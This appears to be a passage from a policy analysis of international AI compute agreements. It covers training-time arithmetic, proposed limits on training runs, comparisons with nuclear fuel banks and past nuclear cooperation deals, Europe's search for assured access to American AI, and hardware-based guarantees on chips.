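The size of a training run is the number of calculations it performs, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). A simple division gives the time:

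training time = FLOP needed ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilization)

Nvidia's H100 chip, a common unit of comparison, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so a real training run achieves only a share of that speed, called its utilization. At 40% utilization, 10,000 H100s perform 4 × 10¹⁸ useful FLOP per second. They would complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 289 days, and 100,000 H100s would complete it in about 29.

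For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). At the time, 10²⁶ FLOP was becoming the standard threshold for extra government scrutiny of a model. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model that Scher and colleagues describe as near the state of the art in August 2025, took only 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

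The table applies the formula to data centers of different sizes and adds Scher and colleagues' view of how easily a government could find them.

| H100 chips | How easy to find | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Hard | 5 years | 495 years |
| 100 | Quite difficult below this size | 289 days | 79 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 3 days | 289 days |
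| 100,000 | Easy | 7 hours | 29 days |

A secret project using 10²⁶ FLOP would need a data center that is hard to hide. But a thousand chips could finish a 10²⁴ FLOP project in a month, and Scher and colleagues are unsure whether inspectors would find a site of that size.

Europe's planned gigafactories would be well above these sizes, with at least 25,000 chips each. Even if its chips were no faster than an H100, the smallest site could match the computing used to train DeepSeek-V3 in three and a half days and reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 116 days. On paper, one site would give Europe enough computing power for a good-enough model. But construction starts only in 2027, and Leicht judges that Europe currently lacks the computing power to train a frontier model. All seven sites together would hold only 7% to 20% of the chips he thinks a frontier project needs.

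### What the sum leaves out

Leicht's estimate is so much larger than the formula suggests because the final training run is only part of the work. Developers first run many experiments to find out what to train. They also need chips to run their own AI coding agents, which speed up research. They then use more computing power for post-training, which turns the raw model into a useful product. Leicht thinks the low training costs often quoted for Chinese models are misleading for this reason. A country that had the chips for a 29-day run but had never trained a large model would probably need much longer.

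A state would also need skilled people. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills to contribute to frontier research. Ward-Jackson and McBride want a permanent laboratory partly because much of this knowledge is tacit, like the know-how that Pilat counts as part of nuclear latency. A team that adapts open models every month will learn how to prepare data and recover from failed runs, but it will learn less about managing a run across 100,000 chips, because people learn that only by doing it.

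Training data is easier to store than expertise, but a state has to collect and clean it before the crisis. Electricity can also be a bottleneck. Leicht's figures imply nearly 2 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the data center, so 100,000 chips would need up to 200 megawatts, as much as the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus. A state that stockpiled chips without connecting them to a power supply could lose months.

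Better algorithms shorten the time needed to train a model. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²³ in two years. Sixteen chips would need five years to train it if they started now, but six or seven months if they started in two years, so their owner would finish sooner by waiting. Some improvements also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, was equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

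Existing weights can remove the need for training. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and released the weights of many of them. A state could download one today and keep it. It could also try to steal a model that its developer has not released. According to Belfield, no AI company in 2024 met the third of five security levels defined by the research organization RAND. That level is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders, not the intelligence agencies of capable states. A successful theft would reduce breakout time to the time needed to copy the files and load them onto chips.

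The formula is therefore most useful for measuring changes within one country. If a state doubles its chips, its training time halves, whatever its other strengths and weaknesses. The formula is much less reliable for ranking countries, because a state with few chips and an excellent research team may be closer to a frontier model than one with many chips and no such team.

### Limits in two proposed agreements

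Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building AI smarter than humans until researchers know how to control it. Their draft agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and could use only methods on an approved list.

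Members would have to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and open it to monitoring. The threshold is meant to make it impractical to break the training ban in secret. Under the same assumptions as before, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues calculate two years because they assume 50% utilization and lower-precision arithmetic, which H100s perform about twice as fast.

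The threshold is less effective at enforcing the limit on further training. Sixteen chips could reach 10²³ FLOP in six months, or in ten weeks under MIRI's assumptions. A state that downloaded a strong open model before joining the agreement could train it past that limit on hardware too small to be monitored.

A substitution hedge would be legal under this draft. Members could keep large data centers and run old models on them, and they could buy chips from each other with a presumption of approval. But they could not fully protect themselves against the agreement's leaders, because the draft allows for chips that the United States and China could jointly switch off if they could not verify a member's compliance. A compliant state might therefore lose its computing power because inspectors could not tell what its chips were doing. Members would also have to concentrate their chips in fewer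 places, partly because this would make the chips easier for other states to strike in a crisis.

The draft would restrict Europe's latent AI capability more tightly. A laboratory could adapt an open model using up to 10²² FLOP without approval and up to 10²³ with it. It could not train a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3, which used about three times the compute limit, so training even a good-enough model could violate the draft. Research restrictions would also stop the laboratory's staff from practicing some of the skills they would need in a crisis.

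The ban on training would still leave much of the breakout capacity in place. A legal data center with 100,000 chips could pass the 10²⁴ limit in about seven hours. MIRI's researchers set the limit below the level they expect to be dangerous, so this breach would not be a catastrophe, and the center would need a month to reach 10²⁶. They concede that leaving chips in place may make breakout too fast. Decommissioning the chips and the factories that make them might lengthen breakout time to a decade or more, but would sacrifice most of AI's present benefits. The researchers rely instead on monitoring and enforcement, with an optional cap on chip production to prevent stockpiling. They also want tighter control over chipmaking equipment than over chips, in case a country joins the agreement, builds a chip industry and then leaves.

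Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would restrict the supply of advanced chips instead of setting a universal ceiling on training. An international agency would certify states that regulate frontier AI properly. Certified states could import the chips, while others could not accumulate "a large quantity" of them. Members could still train frontier models if the runs were not excessively risky.

Belfield does not say how many chips count as a large quantity, though the number would matter a great deal. A limit of 1,000 H100s each would keep outsiders from doing a large training run, since they would need eight years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. They could still run open models for important public services and train a model of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month.

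| | MIRI draft | Secure Chips Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP | No excessively risky training |
| Chips a member can hold | Any number, if inspectors can monitor them | Large quantities while certified |
| Substitution hedge | Legal, but the leaders might switch off its chips | Legal, and hard to take back unless chips need remote approval |
| Breakout hedge | Training and related research banned, chips remain | Members can legally build most of it |

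A member that lost its certification under Belfield's plan would get no new chips. Belfield thinks this is a strong penalty because chips are "hard to stockpile", as new generations arrive so quickly that a company without them soon cannot compete at the frontier. The penalty would hardly affect a hospital running last year's model on last year's chips. This is useful in such an agreement because the recipient can protect its essential services while the provider keeps its leverage over frontier development.

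The penalty may come too late, because it takes a year or more to have an effect and a state with 100,000 chips needs only a month for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Belfield suggests that future chips might need a regularly renewed electronic certificate to keep working. This would remove the delay, but it would also make the substitution hedge revocable and give members a reason to look for chips without such controls. Belfield acknowledges that chip restrictions already encourage smuggling, domestic chip industries and research into methods that need less computing.

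### How chips differ from plutonium

AI chips lose their value much faster than plutonium does. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, and Japan still holds material that its contractors separated decades ago. AI chips typically have a useful life of only a few years, so a state that stockpiled them in 2026 would have a poor reserve by 2030.

The computing needed for a breakout hedge also changes, because frontier models have been taking more of it to train, whereas the IAEA's 8 kg yardstick for a plutonium weapon stays the same. Belfield projected that if past trends continued, the largest training run of 2030 could take 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, ten thousand times as much as GPT-4. The 100,000 H100s that could repeat GPT-4's training in six days would need 158 years for that run. A state must therefore keep spending to preserve a breakout hedge, and if it stops, it gradually loses the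 hedge even if it dismantles nothing. A substitution hedge lasts longer, because an old model can still do the work it did before.

Belfield compares AI capability to uranium enrichment, which is a closer comparison than a plutonium stockpile. Chips resemble centrifuges, since both are equipment that produces something over time, and trained weights resemble the enriched uranium. In Iran's case, removing most of the uranium lengthened breakout time more than halving the number of centrifuges did. The equivalent step in AI would be to remove the weights of models close to the frontier. This would be harder to verify, because inspectors could watch Iran ship its uranium to Russia, but a state that handed over its weights could not prove that it had kept no copy.

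Intent is also harder to infer from chips than from plutonium. Separated plutonium has few civilian uses, so a large stock at least needs an explanation. A large data center is easy to explain because customers pay to use it, but the operator can serve them during the day and train a model on the same machines at night. Inspectors could learn very little about this from satellite pictures of the building. With access, they could look for signs of training, such as unusually heavy traffic between chips, and rerun a sample of the declared work to check the results.

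A stock of unused chips would be more revealing. Chips lose value so quickly that leaving thousands of them idle would be expensive, and a government's willingness to bear that expense would be good evidence that it was hedging. Unused plutonium is weaker evidence because plutonium can be stored for a long time. But a government that understands the expense of idle chips will rent out its reserve until it needs it, and this sensible way to hedge is also the hardest to distinguish from ordinary business.

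AI chips are easier to control than nuclear goods in that their production depends on fewer companies. Belfield notes that each of the main dual-use nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Because there are so few suppliers, they could keep a fairly complete record of where new chips go, and a state that fears a cutoff has few other places to buy.

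### Why a pause gets harder to keep

Breakout time can shrink during an agreement even if everyone complies. Gan models a pause between two countries, one of which starts six months behind. Both stop improving their models but keep adding computing power. Gan then calculates how long the follower would need to reach the level at which the leader stopped if it secretly resumed work.

| Length of the pause so far | Follower's catch-up time |
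|---|---|
| 0 months | 12 months |
| 12 months | 8.61 months |
| 24 months | 5.74 months |

At the start, a follower six months behind needs a year to catch up. About 81% of its initial progress comes from learning what the leader has already discovered, and there is less left to learn as the gap closes. The follower's own research has to cover the rest, and it speeds up as the country installs more chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. Research capacity doubles only every year because extra computing has diminishing returns.

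Gan stresses that these numbers are an illustrative calibration, not a forecast. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. No one has measured how much a real follower learns from the leader.

Gan then asks whether the two countries would still want the agreement as the time to respond shrinks. In the example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats without the other responding in time. If the chance of catching a cheat in time is p, cheating doesn't pay when

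3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p ≤ 2.5

which holds when p is at least 32%. Deterrence thus needs far less than certain detection, although a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. As the catch-up time falls, inspectors have to find violations faster to keep p at 32%, and faster inspection costs more. With Gan's assumed costs, both countries would stop being willing to pay after 18.9 months.

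That date depends heavily on the inputs. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last at least 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could never start. If computing power doubled every three months, the limit would come after 10.9 months. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up, even at the outset, which is too fast for any agreement at the baseline cost. The direction of the result is more credible than any of the dates because it requires only that computing power keeps growing and helps research.

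The model may exaggerate the danger because it counts being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat. In Gan's simulation, the leader resumes work after a 36-month pause and still reaches the most advanced level first. Being overtaken would therefore be a defeat only if the follower's temporary lead were useful in itself, for example in a military crisis. Gan also assumes that computing power grows at the same pace whatever the countries agree, although companies might buy fewer chips if they could not train new models with them.

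Every data center that a recipient with a substitution hedge adds to keep its own services secure also shortens its catch-up time, whether or not it intends this. An inspector who compared only the recipient's models with the provider's would miss the change, because the gap between them would look the same as before.

MIRI's optional cap on chip production would slow the process, and if total computing power stopped growing, the catch-up time in Gan's model would stop falling. But the cap would have to limit computing power rather than the number of chips, because MIRI's researchers want members to be able to replace aging chips, and a new chip does far more calculations than the one it replaces. A country that never owned more than 100,000 chips could still shorten its breakout time with each replacement.

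## Supply guarantees: nuclear fuel banks and assured access to AI

A recipient that trusted its supplier would have less reason to stockpile chips. In nuclear energy, governments have tried to create that trust by setting fuel aside for customers whose supplier fails to deliver. The United States has also promised to help secure fuel for the UAE, which agreed not to make its own. In June 2026 the EU asked the United States for a comparable promise about AI and did not get one.

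### Three reserves of reactor fuel

The IAEA keeps 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, the basic ingredient of power reactor fuel, at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. Its board authorized this fuel bank in December 2010, and the bank began operating nine years later. A 1,000-megawatt reactor uses roughly 25 tonnes a year, so the stock could run one for about three and a half years. The UAE's four larger reactors would use it up in about eight months.

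The IAEA calls the bank a last resort. A government can buy from the bank if exceptional circumstances have interrupted the fuel supply to a power plant and the government cannot get fuel from the market, another government or any other source. The government must also have accepted IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material and be complying with them. The agency's director general decides whether a request meets these criteria and keeps the agency's board informed. The board does not have to vote on each delivery, which should make it harder for a hostile member to block one.

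Russia and the United States each set up a reserve of their own at about the same time.

| Reserve | Size | Owner | Who decides on a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA bank, Kazakhstan | 90 tonnes | IAEA | IAEA director general |
| Angarsk, Siberia | 120 tonnes | Russia | IAEA director general asks, Russia has agreed in advance to supply |
| American Assured Fuel Supply | About 230 tonnes | US Department of Energy | US government |

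The Angarsk reserve is for countries that lose their supply for political rather than technical reasons, but few Western governments would want to rely on it now, after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The American reserve consists of surplus weapons uranium that the Department of Energy diluted. It offers little comfort to a customer that fears Washington will cut it off. Even the IAEA's bank depends on Kazakhstan's neighbors, because Kazakhstan has no sea route to world markets and shipments have to cross Russia or China.

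Nobody had asked the IAEA's bank for fuel since it opened, according to a report from its operator cited in The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. Neither of the other reserves is known to have supplied a foreign customer whose usual supply had failed. The reserves can be useful without being used, but no one has seen whether the director general would release fuel over the objections of a major power.

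A reserve in neutral hands has one clear advantage over a domestic hedge, because its holder can refuse to release it to a state that has broken its promises. In the earlier example, a domestic hedge that avoids 40% of the loss also lowers the expected penalty for a breach from $40 billion to $24 billion. Suppose a neutral reserve avoided the same 40%, but only for states in good standing. A wrongful cutoff would cost $30 billion instead of $50 billion, while the expected penalty for a breach would stay at $40 billion.

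The bank would also make a domestic hedge less attractive. If the hedge cost $1 billion a year and avoided 40% of the remaining $30 billion loss, it would save $12 billion in a cutoff. It would be worth buying only if p, the yearly risk of a wrongful cutoff, exceeded 8.3%, compared with 5% without the bank.

### Why many states objected

Many developing countries distrusted fuel guarantees. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that suppliers guarantee fuel to countries that renounced enrichment and reprocessing, and refuse to sell those technologies to any country without a working plant. In 2006 six supplier governments proposed a backup supply system for countries that chose not to pursue enrichment or reprocessing. Governments that had neither technology saw these proposals as permanently dividing countries that made nuclear fuel from those that had to buy it. They also argued that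 the NPT gave them a right to peaceful nuclear technology, which even a nominally voluntary guarantee might erode.

Eight members of the IAEA's board, including Argentina and Brazil, voted against the Angarsk plan in November 2009. A year later the board approved the IAEA's own bank with no votes against, although six members, again including Argentina and Brazil, abstained. By then the objectors had largely got what they wanted, since a country can buy from the bank without renouncing anything, and the IAEA states that the bank does not affect members' rights to develop their own fuel facilities.

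The bank requires no restraint beyond inspections, so its record does not show whether states would give up enrichment in exchange for guaranteed fuel. No state is known to have given up enrichment because of the three reserves, and South Korea and Saudi Arabia have both sought it since the reserves opened. Saudi Arabia, at least, is probably not worried mainly about a fuel cutoff. Its crown prince has said that the kingdom would acquire nuclear weapons if Iran did, and a supply of reactor fuel would not address that concern.

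The conditions for releasing fuel would also have excluded the states that built enrichment plants after the American restrictions of the 1970s. Argentina and Brazil refused inspections of all their nuclear facilities, so neither could have bought from a bank with the IAEA's rules. Argentina's immediate need was for research reactor fuel, which the bank does not supply. South Korea would have qualified, but it wanted plutonium and was worried that American troops would leave.

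### What the UAE received for giving up enrichment

The UAE made the bargain the objectors had feared. In 2008 it announced that it would rely on foreign fuel instead of developing enrichment or reprocessing, and its agreement with the United States made this policy legally binding. President Obama called this the first such obligation in an American agreement of this type, in his message in *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States and the* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2009). The 30-year agreement took effect on December 17, 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program* (2009).

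The agreement gives the United States strong leverage over the UAE. If the UAE materially violates the ban, the United States can stop cooperating, demand the return of what it supplied and end the agreement on 90 days' notice. In exceptional circumstances, it can also require the UAE to send away plutonium or enriched uranium covered by the agreement. The UAE had to accept the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, before the United States would license any nuclear exports.

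The American promise of fuel is much softer. The United States "shall endeavor" to take the steps that are "necessary and feasible" to ensure a reliable supply, so if the UAE lost American fuel, it could not easily prove that Washington had broken its promise. When the two governments decide how much fuel the UAE may hold, they must also take account of its decision not to make any. That requirement could justify a larger stock of fuel on Emirati soil, which would be a substitution hedge built into the agreement.

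The UAE got better protection from the fuel market. In 2012 its nuclear company spread its purchases among six suppliers, including Russian, French and British firms. No single government could quickly cut off all six, so the UAE had a secure supply without an enrichment plant. It had also announced its policy of forgoing enrichment before any of the three reserves was stocked, so the reserves cannot explain that choice. The UAE later helped pay for the IAEA's bank.

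The agreement also protects the UAE from losing out because of its restraint. The United States confirmed that the UAE's terms would be no less favorable than those in its peaceful nuclear agreements with any other Middle Eastern country without nuclear weapons. If a neighbor gets better terms, the UAE can ask to discuss amending its own. The provision was modeled on a 1981 agreement with Egypt.

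The 2015 deal that let Iran enrich uranium gave the UAE a grievance but probably no formal claim, because this clause covers only American nuclear cooperation agreements and the Iran deal was not one. The UAE kept its promise anyway. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reports that when a congressman asked an American nuclear official in September 2015 whether the UAE had sought to escape its ban, the official said he knew of no such request.

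### A better offer for Saudi Arabia

The United States has now negotiated more generous terms with Saudi Arabia, the UAE's neighbor. On July 22, 2026, the two countries' energy ministers signed a 30-year nuclear cooperation agreement worth tens of billions of dollars, mostly in reactors. The Arab Gulf States Institute's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) reports that a two-year joint study would examine whether enrichment in the kingdom made commercial sense. If enrichment went ahead, the Cato Institute's *Three Problems with the US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) explains, it would start below 5% and could reach 20% after further review.

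Saudi Arabia also does not have to adopt the Additional Protocol. Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) objects that the bilateral inspections that replace it appear to cover only sites where the two countries work together. IAEA director general Rafael Grossi considers the inspection provisions satisfactory. Outsiders cannot fully judge the enrichment terms because the administration has refused to declassify two side letters it sent to Congress.

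The day after the signing, Trump added a condition that is not in the text. He said the agreement would take effect only if Saudi Arabia joined the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognized Israel, and his press secretary said that otherwise "the deal is off" (Hindustan Times' *A pact, then a spanner*). Trump also said there would be no enrichment. Saudi Arabia has long insisted that it will recognize Israel only in return for a clear path to a Palestinian state.

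Trump submitted the Saudi civilian nuclear agreement to Congress on August 24, and the 90-day review began on September 14, according to Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Two Senate Democrats push last-ditch effort to block Saudi nuclear deal* (2026). In early December the Senate was about to vote on a resolution to block it. According to WPXI's *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote*, an Associated Press report, the vote would probably be close, but Congress was unlikely to stop the agreement because both chambers would have to pass the resolution and Trump could veto it. Once the review ends in mid-December, the two governments can bring the agreement into force by exchanging diplomatic letters. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and the resolution's two sponsors have promised to keep trying to stop or tighten the deal.

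If the agreement takes effect, the UAE will have a good case for asking to drop its ban. Granting the request would end the first binding renunciation that Washington obtained in such an agreement, and refusing it would make the clause look worthless to future partners. An AI agreement with the same clause would raise this problem with every new member. The clause makes it safer to join early, because later members cannot get a better deal, but an exception for one member could release all the others from their commitments.

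Trump's added condition, recognition of Israel, is a different kind of warning because it has nothing to do with how Saudi Arabia uses a reactor. If a provider can add conditions after signing, a recipient can follow the agreed terms and still lose access, so p rises even if the agreement's text is unchanged.

Saudi Arabia reached the announced nuclear deal with the United States without renouncing enrichment, partly because it had other suppliers. The Straits Times' *US announces nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia* notes that the kingdom has long said it could work with China or Russia instead. Secretary of State Marco Rubio defends the agreement as a way to keep those two countries out. Alternatives do not decide the outcome alone, since the UAE accepted stricter terms in 2009 although it too could buy from others. But a provider that fears losing a customer will find it hard to insist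 on restraint.

### Europe asks for assured access

Europe sought assured access to American AI days after the suspension of Anthropic's models. The European Commission confirmed on June 25, 2026, that it had joined Pax Silica (CNA's *EU joins US-led 'Pax Silica' on securing AI, chip supply chains*). Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital policy official, went to Washington to sign the declaration. Reiners reports that his first request was for guaranteed access to advanced American chips and AI models, and that he came home without even an informal promise.

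The EU did get informal assurances that it would not have to copy American export controls, for example on chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML. France had held up membership and dropped its objections after receiving them. ASML's machines are Europe's strongest bargaining asset, because the most advanced AI chips cannot be made without them. Europe kept its freedom to decide who buys the machines but did not trade any of it for access to American models.

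At their June summit, G7 leaders also discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to frontier American models. The talks had produced no such scheme by October, when Reiners wrote that American controls on these models had only tightened since the summit. His claim is hard to reconcile with the end of the Anthropic suspension on June 30, though Washington kept the power to reimpose it.

The EU has gained some access without a guarantee. In May the Commission could examine frontier models only if companies volunteered them (The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*). OpenAI offered a cybersecurity model, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about an earlier version of Mythos had produced nothing definite. The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model in September, after a delay of about three months (Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's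 most powerful model, months later* (2026)). The company or the American government could presumably withdraw that access as easily as they withdrew Fable in June.

The State Department would rather talk Europe out of building alternatives to American technology than guarantee it access. Under Secretary Jacob Helberg, who represents the United States in Pax Silica, has called Europe's pursuit of digital sovereignty backward and counterproductive. The economic argument is reasonable, since replacing American technology would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and might leave European companies with worse products. But Reiners points out that Helberg did not address why Europe wants sovereignty. If Europe thinks it is now more likely to lose access, arguments about cost will not persuade it to stop building alternatives.

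Reiners wants the United States to reassure Europe by guaranteeing access. Washington would probably never sign a guarantee without a security exception, because no American government is likely to promise to leave a dangerous model on sale abroad. But a broad exception would have allowed the June order, which suspended Anthropic's models over an alleged security flaw.

A narrower promise might work better. The United States could agree to treat trusted partners no worse than American customers when it restricts a model. Officials could still recall an unsafe product, but they would have to recall it from Americans too, and American companies would complain loudly if the reason was weak. In June, Americans lost access too, but only by accident, so such a promise would become more valuable once companies can check their users' nationality.

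### What each device would cost the provider

A good guarantee lowers p without lowering q, the chance of a cutoff after a real breach. The available devices vary widely in how well they do this.

| Device | Risk of a wrongful cutoff | Provider's leverage against a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Long contract with a company | Hardly lower, since its government can override it | Nearly all kept |
| Long commitment by a government | Lower, if the exceptions are narrow | Mostly kept, if a breach is one of the exceptions |
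| Notice period | About the same, but the loss is smaller | Partly lost if violators get notice too |
| Compute-for-access deal | Lower, because a cutoff also hurts the provider | Lower for the same reason |
| Recipient's own copy of the weights | Close to zero for that version | Lost for that version, kept for later ones |
| Model locked in trusted hardware with no off switch | Close to zero for that version | Lost for running the model, but retraining stays blocked |
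| Shared control of an off switch | Much lower | Depends on who has the deciding vote |

A contract with an AI company protects the customer from a price rise or a change of business plan, but the company still has to obey orders from its government, as Anthropic did in June. Only the American government can promise not to issue such orders, much as it gave Japan 30 years' advance consent to reprocess spent nuclear fuel.

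Notice periods are easy to offer and suit customers that mainly need time. With three months' warning, a hospital could move to an open-weight model before losing the old one. But a violator could use the same three months to train models. A data center with 100,000 H100 chips could complete three runs of 10²⁶ FLOP before a 90-day notice expired. An agreement could let existing services continue during the notice period but stop large training runs immediately, which would require monitoring that can distinguish training from running those services.

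In a compute-for-access deal, the recipient supplies something the provider needs, such as sites and electricity for data centers, in return for a guaranteed share of the computing power or the models. The Gulf states' investments in American AI have a similar effect even without a formal guarantee. If cutting off a partner would shut down a tenth of a provider's own computing power, the provider will be reluctant to do it without good reason. It will also hesitate after a real breach, especially a small one. These deals are therefore better suited to ordinary trade than to securing restraint, unless the provider spreads its data centers across enough countries that it can do without any one of them.

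Giving the recipient a copy of the weights is the most reliable guarantee and the hardest to undo. The recipient could run the model for as long as it had chips, and could also retrain it, possibly past the limits it had agreed to. A neutral body could instead hold an encrypted copy and release it only after a wrongful cutoff. This would be the closest AI equivalent to the fuel bank in Kazakhstan, but released weights last indefinitely, whereas reactors use up fuel, so a country that draws on the fuel bank still needs a regular supplier. The stored model would also need frequent replacement to stay ahead of the open-weight models anyone can download, which are perhaps six months behind the frontier.

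### Hardware that both sides could trust

Researchers have proposed building guarantees into the chips themselves. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study a device called a flexHEG, in which an extra processor beside an AI chip lets others verify what the chip has done and will do. In principle, such a device could hold a model that the recipient can run but cannot copy or retrain into a better one. The provider would give up control over the model's use, including the ability to switch it off.

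A recipient would have to believe that the provider had not hidden an off switch in the design. Chinese regulators already raised this suspicion about Nvidia's H20, an ordinary chip. Aarne and Petrie suggest that an international team could design the processor together and justify every choice. Rival blocs could also each contribute a processor built to the same specification, and the device would lock itself if their outputs differed. Neither bloc could then exploit a backdoor in its own processor without the mismatch exposing it. Aarne and Petrie think the duplication might raise security costs from about 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

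Inspectors would also have to check the factory's output. Aarne and Petrie propose testing one finished device in a thousand at random. If someone slipped 1,000 tampered devices into production, this would have a 63% chance of picking at least one of them. With 10,000 tampered devices, the chance would be over 99.99%. Random testing therefore suits a recipient that fears a mass shutdown, because an off switch would have to be in far more than 1,000 chips to matter. It is much weaker protection for a provider worried about a handful of altered chips, since one might be enough to extract a model. It also does not help if the flaw is in the approved design, since every chip would then match it.

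The matching rule can create a new risk of cutoff. If both processors must agree before the chip runs, either bloc can stop the other's computing by refusing. Suppose each has a 5% chance a year of refusing for a bad reason, independently of the other. The annual chance of a wrongful stoppage would then be 9.75%, almost twice the risk from a single provider. A recipient would prefer that the chip keep running unless both sides agree to stop it. But a recipient that has broken the agreement will never consent to its own punishment, so this rule would reduce q to zero.

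Giving a neutral body a vote on shutdowns could preserve most of the penalty. Suppose two of three parties (the provider, the recipient and the neutral body) must agree before a shutdown. In the earlier example, the provider acting alone cuts off an innocent recipient with probability 5% and a guilty one with probability 80%. If the neutral body judges independently and gets 10% of cases wrong, those figures fall to 0.5% and 72%. The $1 billion domestic hedge is then no longer worth buying. The penalty for a breach, minus the expected loss a compliant state faces anyway, falls only from $37.5 billion to $35.75 billion.

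The neutral body would need good evidence quickly to be right nine times out of ten. The IAEA has inspectors and decades of practice, yet it missed South Korea's laboratory experiments for about 20 years. No comparable agency exists for AI. Aarne and Petrie expect early flexHEGs to be improvised on particular chips, and these may not be trustworthy enough for international use. A government that signed an agreement before better flexHEGs arrived would be relying either on chips that one side could control more easily or on chips that nobody could switch off.

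## When revocability leads to hedging, and when hedging weakens restraint

Every supply guarantee requires the provider to give up something, if only the freedom to change its mind. Offering one makes sense if fear of a cutoff leads recipients to hedge, and if hedging makes them more likely to break their promises. These two claims need separate evidence, because a state can hold latent capability for decades and still keep its promises, as Japan has.

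### Ten cases compared

In the table, "security dependence" means how much the recipient relies on the provider for its defense, and "visibility" means how easily outsiders could track the hedge.

| Case | Ease of withdrawal | Past cutoff or change of terms | Other suppliers | Cost of the hedge | Security dependence | Visibility | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan: reprocessing consent, protection | Low until 2018, moderate since | Only pressure, in 1977 | None for protection | High, but paid as energy policy | High | High | Large latency, promise kept |
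| Argentina and Brazil: fuel | High | 1974 (Brazil), 1978 (both) | West Germany, Canada | High | Low | Low | Secret enrichment, no bomb |
| South Korea: troops, reactors | High | Troop cuts from 1970 | France, which would not resist Washington | Risk to the alliance | Very high | Partial | French plant dropped, small secret experiments |
| Taiwan: protection, reactors | High | Defense treaty ended in 1980 | None for protection | Risk to the alliance | Very high | Low | Secret work until 1988 |
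| North Korea: oil, reactors | High for oil | Reactors years late | Few | Low, since the plutonium plant existed | None | High for plutonium, low for enrichment | Secret enrichment, then breakout |
| Iran: sanctions relief | High | 2018 | China bought some oil | High | None | High until 2021 | Limits kept for a year after the cutoff, then exceeded |
| UAE: reactor fuel | Moderate | None | Several | High | High | No hedge | Promise kept |
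| Europe: AI models | Very high | June 2026 | Chinese open-weight models | Low for stored models, about $500 billion for the frontier | High | High | More urgency behind existing plans |
| Gulf states: AI chips | High for new chips | Restrictions from 2023 | Huawei, at a political price | Out of reach | Fairly high | No announced reserve | Closer ties to Washington |
| China: AI chips | High | 2022, 2025 | Huawei | High, but affordable | None | High | More domestic chips |

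### From revocability to hedging

The provider could withdraw the benefit in all ten cases, so revocability alone can't explain why Brazil developed centrifuges and the UAE did not. Experience of a cutoff explains more. Argentina, Brazil, South Korea and China all invested more in their own capability after the United States withdrew something or changed its terms, whereas nobody had interrupted the UAE's nuclear supply. But both Gulf states had seen Washington restrict chip sales and still built no reserve, because they had no affordable way to replace American chips.

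Building at home is usually the most expensive form of protection, and governments seem to try cheaper ones first. Japan bargained for longer terms, the UAE spread its fuel orders among six companies, and Gulf funds bought stakes in American AI developers. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, describes a similar approach in South Korea, Singapore and India, which she calls technological swing states. They delay commitments and keep access to both American and Chinese technology, because choosing a side too early could lock them into the wrong suppliers or standards. This kind of hedging adds nothing to breakout capacity, so the designer of an AI agreement should much prefer it to national chip stockpiles.

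Comparing states that face strict terms with states that don't is a poor way to measure how those terms affect hedging, because providers attach the strictest conditions to recipients they distrust, and those recipients often have other reasons to hedge. In a hypothetical group of 100 states, the provider distrusts 20. Half of the distrusted states hedge whatever the terms, and so do a tenth of the other 80. The provider imposes strict terms on 16 of the distrusted states and 10 of the rest. Nine of the 26 states under strict terms hedge, or 35%, compared with nine of the other 74, or 12%. Strict terms appear to nearly triple the rate of hedging, although in this example they have no effect.

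China's chip policy is an example of hedging against revocable access. Washington capped H200 sales to China and tested the chips because it saw China as a rival, and the same rivalry made China want its own chips.

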